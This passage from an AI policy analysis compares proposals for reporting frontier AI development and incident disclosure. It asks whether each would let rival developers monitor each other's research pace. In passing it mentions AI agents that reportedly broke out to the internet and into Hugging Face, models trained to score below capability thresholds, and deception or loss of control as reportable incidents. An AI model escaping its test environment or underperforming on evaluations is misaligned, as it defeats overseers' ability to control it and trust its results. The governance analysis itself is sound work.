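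The filings would be more believable than California's summaries because developers would have to keep records that officials could inspect. Knowingly false statements would bring penalties, though the blueprint does not set their size. In the earlier example, a developer gained $200 million by racing alone for a quarter. If inspectors had a 10% chance of catching a false filing, the penalty alone would make lying unprofitable only if it exceeded $2 billion. The EU's maximum fine for these models, 3% of worldwide turnover, would be that large only for a company with turnover above about $67 billion.

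Besides spotting a race, officials could use the figures to study the effects of automating AI research and to set thresholds for it. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers disagree about what AI's growing role in AI research implies. ARI argues that the filings would provide evidence on whether automation leads to runaway acceleration or stalls. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, proposes thresholds for the automated research most likely to pose severe risks. A developer that crossed one would face incentives to move computing power and staff into serving users or making further automation safer.

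### Wider incident reports

Arnold and Llerena, of the Institute for Law and AI, want governments to receive regular reports on nonpublic models and reports of many more incidents. They would require a report when an event is likely to change what officials or the public believe about the risks. Such an event might be unexpected, reveal an advanced ability in a dangerous field such as biology, or expose a failure of safety or security. Loss of control or deception would be enough to require a report, but events involving neither could also qualify, even if nobody was hurt.

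Under the proposed rules, OpenAI would probably have had to report the signs its staff noticed in May and June 2026, before its agents broke into Hugging Face. It is a security failure when agents reach the internet without permission, whether or not they deceive anyone.

A wider definition would help rivals only if developers had many more of these incidents when racing than when holding back. In the two-developer example (T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1), a developer might have a reportable incident in 20% of quarters when it holds back and in 60% when it races. If every incident becomes public, restraint then requires a discount factor of at least 0.83, compared with 0.95 for the rare accidents considered earlier. But if the wider rule covers so many minor failures that the figures rise to 40% and 70%, restraint fails at any discount factor below 1. Officials could learn from all the reports, but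 rivals would need a way to identify the serious incidents.

Arnold and Llerena would accept slower reports for most incidents so that companies can deal with the problem first. A developer might file a short notice and send the details later, and only a small group of severe incidents would need an immediate response. Developers would report on internal models on a schedule instead of just before a release, when they are under pressure to finish their assessments quickly. This should improve the assessments, but the observation lag would still be as long as the reporting period.

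The proposal would give agencies the power to investigate incidents and refine the rules. Existing incident reports can omit what outsiders most need to know, such as how hard the test environment was to escape or how long the company took to notice the incident. Governments could inform the public where appropriate, but companies might anonymise and combine their reports, which would leave rivals unable to tell which developer had the incident.

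### METR and the case for public evidence

METR has proposed a way to better inform the public about the risk that people lose control of frontier AI, which would also inform rival developers. In a 2025 comment on the US government's AI action plan, METR recommended that officials measure how far leading developers had automated their research and prepare for a possible requirement to report large training runs and deployments. In September, its president told a Senate subcommittee that policymakers needed "reliable, factual information" about what evaluators had observed (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026).

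Writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks outside groups could usefully verify pacing commitments, but worries that the discussion has moved faster than the science. Companies do not make standardised safety claims that an evaluator could confirm or refute. They publish results from tests of whether models behave as intended, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra proposes publishing the evidence so that researchers can examine the judgements based on it and develop safety standards.

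This is a serious objection to having an evaluator publish only a pass or fail result. Cotra is writing mainly about loss of control, and pace is probably easier to measure, but METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration still covered a wide range. If rivals could see the evidence, they would not have to trust the evaluator's verdict.

Detailed evidence could undermine tacit restraint by showing rivals how close the race is or when they would gain most from breaking restraint. Rivals could also interpret the same evidence differently. One developer might conclude that a competitor had tripled its speed and start to race, while another saw an increase of only 30% and thought the first had broken restraint for no reason. A verdict from a trusted evaluator avoids that disagreement, because everyone knows which result counts as a breach. The verdict could also be published alongside evidence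 about conduct only, with capability scores kept confidential.

### Options for strengthening the existing laws

Kwon and Casper describe several options without recommending one. A law could require a new assessment when a model shows a specified ability, such as sophisticated deception, or when the company gives it certain kinds of work. Reports triggered this way would arrive closer to important changes than reports due on a fixed schedule. But a company might train its models to score below the threshold on tests, and officials would have to keep revising the thresholds as models improved.

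Oversight could also be continuous, with automated tools monitoring an internal system while it runs. American nuclear regulators already have inspectors at power plants who can see monitoring data in real time. Continuous oversight would inform officials very quickly, but the more intensive it was, the more it would burden companies.

Kwon and Casper also suggest procedures for escalation when a report shows a certain capability or level of risk. They want to improve the regulator's oversight, but rivals could also learn from an escalation if the agency announced that it had placed a named developer under closer supervision. Competitors would get a prompt warning without reading the confidential report, though they would still have to work out whether the developer had sped up or had built a riskier model at its usual pace.

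In the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues describe SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies verify their claims. California still has to decide which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports by importance. Singer, Bateman and colleagues think the state will also need to get enough information about serious incidents and respond to the possibility that AI fully automates AI research.

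Better verification would make the summaries more believable to officials, but California would probably need to change the law before rivals could benefit. The worry that outside experts might later join a competitor would also remain. One of the writers of *Trust but Verify* has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. ARI would restrict moves between examiners and the companies they examine.

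### The bills in Congress

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which had become law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of AI models, let the government block dangerous ones, and leave stronger state laws in place.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Under such a rule, a regulator learns little about a model whose developer never plans to release it. Kwon and Casper found the same weakness in an older bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. Under that bill, the Department of Energy could ask any covered developer for its code, training data and model weights. But its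 ban on deploying a model without complying applies only when the model leaves the developer's custody, so a company could use a very capable model internally for years without triggering it.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so the regulator would find it harder to issue a simple verdict that rivals could act on. Its evaluations could still give officials better evidence than a company's own summary.

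The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would do the most to expose internal work. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. If the government could enforce such a limit, developers would depend much less on their own trigger strategies, but the government would still need an agreed measure of capability growth. Most of the draft's provisions would start 18 months after passage, which would be January 2029 if Congress passed it in July 2027.

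Two other measures would involve the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act would direct it to decide what developers must disclose to the agency and to the public (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2026)). Developers would have to disclose the computing power used to train and run a model, but the bill adds no new penalties, according to Alston Privacy. Rivals would see any figures made public. However, the bill's sponsors emphasise uses such as health care and lending, so it seems better suited to models that affect the public directly than to internal research models. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold (2026)) reported on a separate measure in September that would have the FTC enforce disclosure by certain AI companies.

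The Senate was also considering the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which ARI urged it to pass. Better protection for employees would make any of these reports more believable.

Any of these bills that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will take the majority in the new Congress, and a technology coalition has already asked it to set AI safety standards (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*).

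The table compares the proposals as ways for rivals to monitor each other.

| Proposal | Informative about pace | Prompt | Visible to rivals | Believable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARI's filings | Yes, if they separate types of research | Quarterly; four business days for material changes | Safety summaries and industry totals | Fairly, with inspected records |
| Arnold and Llerena's reports | Partly; they focus on risk | On a schedule; faster for severe incidents | Only what officials publish | More so with investigative powers |
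| Cotra's public evidence | Potentially, if it covers conduct | No set schedule | Yes | Outsiders can examine it |
| Kwon and Casper's options | Depends on the trigger | Continuous at best | Not unless officials announce escalation | Yes, with expert inspectors |
| Carnegie's approach to SB 53 | Little under the current duties | Mostly quarterly | No | Better, with stronger verification |
| FRONTIER Act | Depends on the evaluations | Depends on the regulator | Only what officials publish | More than a self-report |
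| MONITOR Act's approval rule | Little for models that stay internal | Before release | Only what officials publish | More than a self-report |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Probably | Continuous at best, after an 18-month wait | Only what officials publish | Depends on trust in the government |

Developers may find it hard to trust the government. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that a White House office had asked officials at the Commerce Department's AI safety centre to report to it informally, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. Developers that suspected political influence might discount a government finding that a competitor was pacing, and might hesitate to send their own figures to the same officials.

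### Trade secrets and security

Companies fear that competitors could learn their methods from a leak, a public-records request or a security breach. Kwon and Casper accept that models and the methods for building and testing them are legitimate trade secrets, but note that regulators of banks, nuclear plants and medicines already handle confidential material. That is a good reply when only officials need the information, but the same confidentiality prevents rivals from using the reports to monitor each other.

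A coarse public figure could avoid much of this conflict. For instance, an agency could announce whether a developer's computing for capabilities research had grown by less than 10%, 10–50% or more than 50% since the last quarter. Competitors would learn something about the developer's pace but almost nothing about how it trained its models. A developer could object that even this would reveal its strategy, and to some extent it would, since its strategy is what rivals need to monitor.

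Security is a stronger reason for limiting reports. Internal models are attractive targets for theft, and METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* acknowledges that transparency can come at the expense of security. The danger depends on what a developer must hand over. A government store of model weights, which officials could build under the Risk Evaluation Act, would give thieves a second target, while a percentage reported each quarter would be of little use to them.

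Competition can also weaken security directly. Kwon and Casper point out that isolating a model from the internet and vetting staff and suppliers cost money and slow a company down. Developers that fear losing a race have a reason to skip these measures. Public reports might therefore improve security overall if they helped sustain restraint, even though each report revealed some information.

### Cost and the advantage to large companies

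Every reporting rule must specify which developers it covers. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that defining this too broadly would impose unnecessary regulation on relatively harmless models. A fixed compliance cost would also be a greater burden on developers with smaller budgets. If complying cost $2 million a year, that would equal 2% of the training budget of a company that spent $100 million on training, compared with 0.02% for one that spent $10 billion.

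Smaller companies have some reason to suspect the rules that large ones support. In *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*, Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026) compared what Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had asked for and noted that some competitors had objected. The paper found varied proposals but few clear rules. In October, ARI raised concerns about safety standards and the displacement of state law in Anthropic's draft federal bill.

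Secret rules make the problem worse. In September a coalition of left- and right-wing groups asked the White House to publish its framework for reviewing frontier models. Large companies had been able to read the framework, but most open-source developers had not (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). Publishing the rules would be a simple remedy and would not require publishing the companies' answers.

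Exempting small developers reduces compliance costs but leaves a gap in the monitoring. ARI's $100 million threshold is a reasonable compromise while frontier training costs far more than that. If better algorithms brought the cost of a leading model below the threshold, a small company could race without reporting anything, and large companies would have less reason to hold back. A rule could require a wider group of developers to disclose one easily reported item, such as the date of first internal use, and require detailed figures only from the largest.

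### The incentive not to look for risks

A company that must report whatever it finds may look less carefully, so Arnold and Llerena want minimum requirements for assessments. ARI would also prevent developers from being penalized only for a truthful disclosure, and would protect those that correct their mistakes in good faith. Figures from computing logs also help because a company creates the logs in the course of its work, so it cannot avoid a bad result by skipping a test.

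Evidence from American company reports suggests that these details matter. Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, examined more than 7,800 filings in which companies mentioned AI and found about two-thirds of them overwhelmingly positive. The filings were on the form that ARI uses as the model for its four-day notices. Companies write them for investors and may have had good news to report, so the result does not prove that they were hiding problems. But it is a reason to specify the figures in advance instead of letting each developer choose what to mention.

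A law can protect a developer from government punishment for truthfully reporting a large increase in research speed. But if rivals can read the report, the law cannot stop them from racing in response, so a developer that has stopped exercising restraint still has a reason to falsify its report. Published figures would therefore need closer auditing than confidential ones.
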